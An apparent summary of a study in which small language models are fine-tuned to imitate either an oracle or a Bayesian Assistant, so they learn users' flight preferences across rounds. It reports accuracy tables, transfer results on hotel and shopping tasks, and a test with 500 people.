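Researchers fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to imitate one of two teachers. The "oracle" had access to the user's preferences and always recommended the right flight. The Bayesian Assistant started without information about which of the 624 users it was serving, updated the probability of each after every choice, and recommended flights accordingly. Its first recommendation was a guess, but it was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

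| Model | Before training | After oracle teaching | After Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The figures are accuracies after five rounds, and random guessing would give 33%. Bayesian teaching also worked better on tasks the models had not trained on. When Gemma recommended hotels, for example, it was right 66% of the time after Bayesian teaching and 53% after oracle teaching. On a shopping task with real products, the figures were 73% and 61%. Training with DPO instead of imitation gave similar results.

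Qiu and colleagues suggest that imitating the Assistant's guesses teaches a model to remain uncertain and to update its beliefs. Alternatively, the oracle's answers may be noisy examples of good guessing. Suppose a user's earlier choices give the first flight a 60% chance of being the right one. The Assistant always recommends that flight, while the oracle recommends it to only 60% of users who made those choices. The other 40% of the oracle's recommendations depend on preferences that the model cannot yet know. With enough examples, a model could average out this noise, so more training data might narrow the gap between the two teachers.

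The experimenters also tested the models with 500 people. All the models did worse than they had with simulated users, because people's choices often contradicted their stated preferences. The models that had learned from the Bayesian Assistant still beat those that had learned from the oracle. They also beat the Assistant itself, perhaps because it assumes that users always choose consistently, so a single inconsistent choice can lead it to rule out the right preferences.
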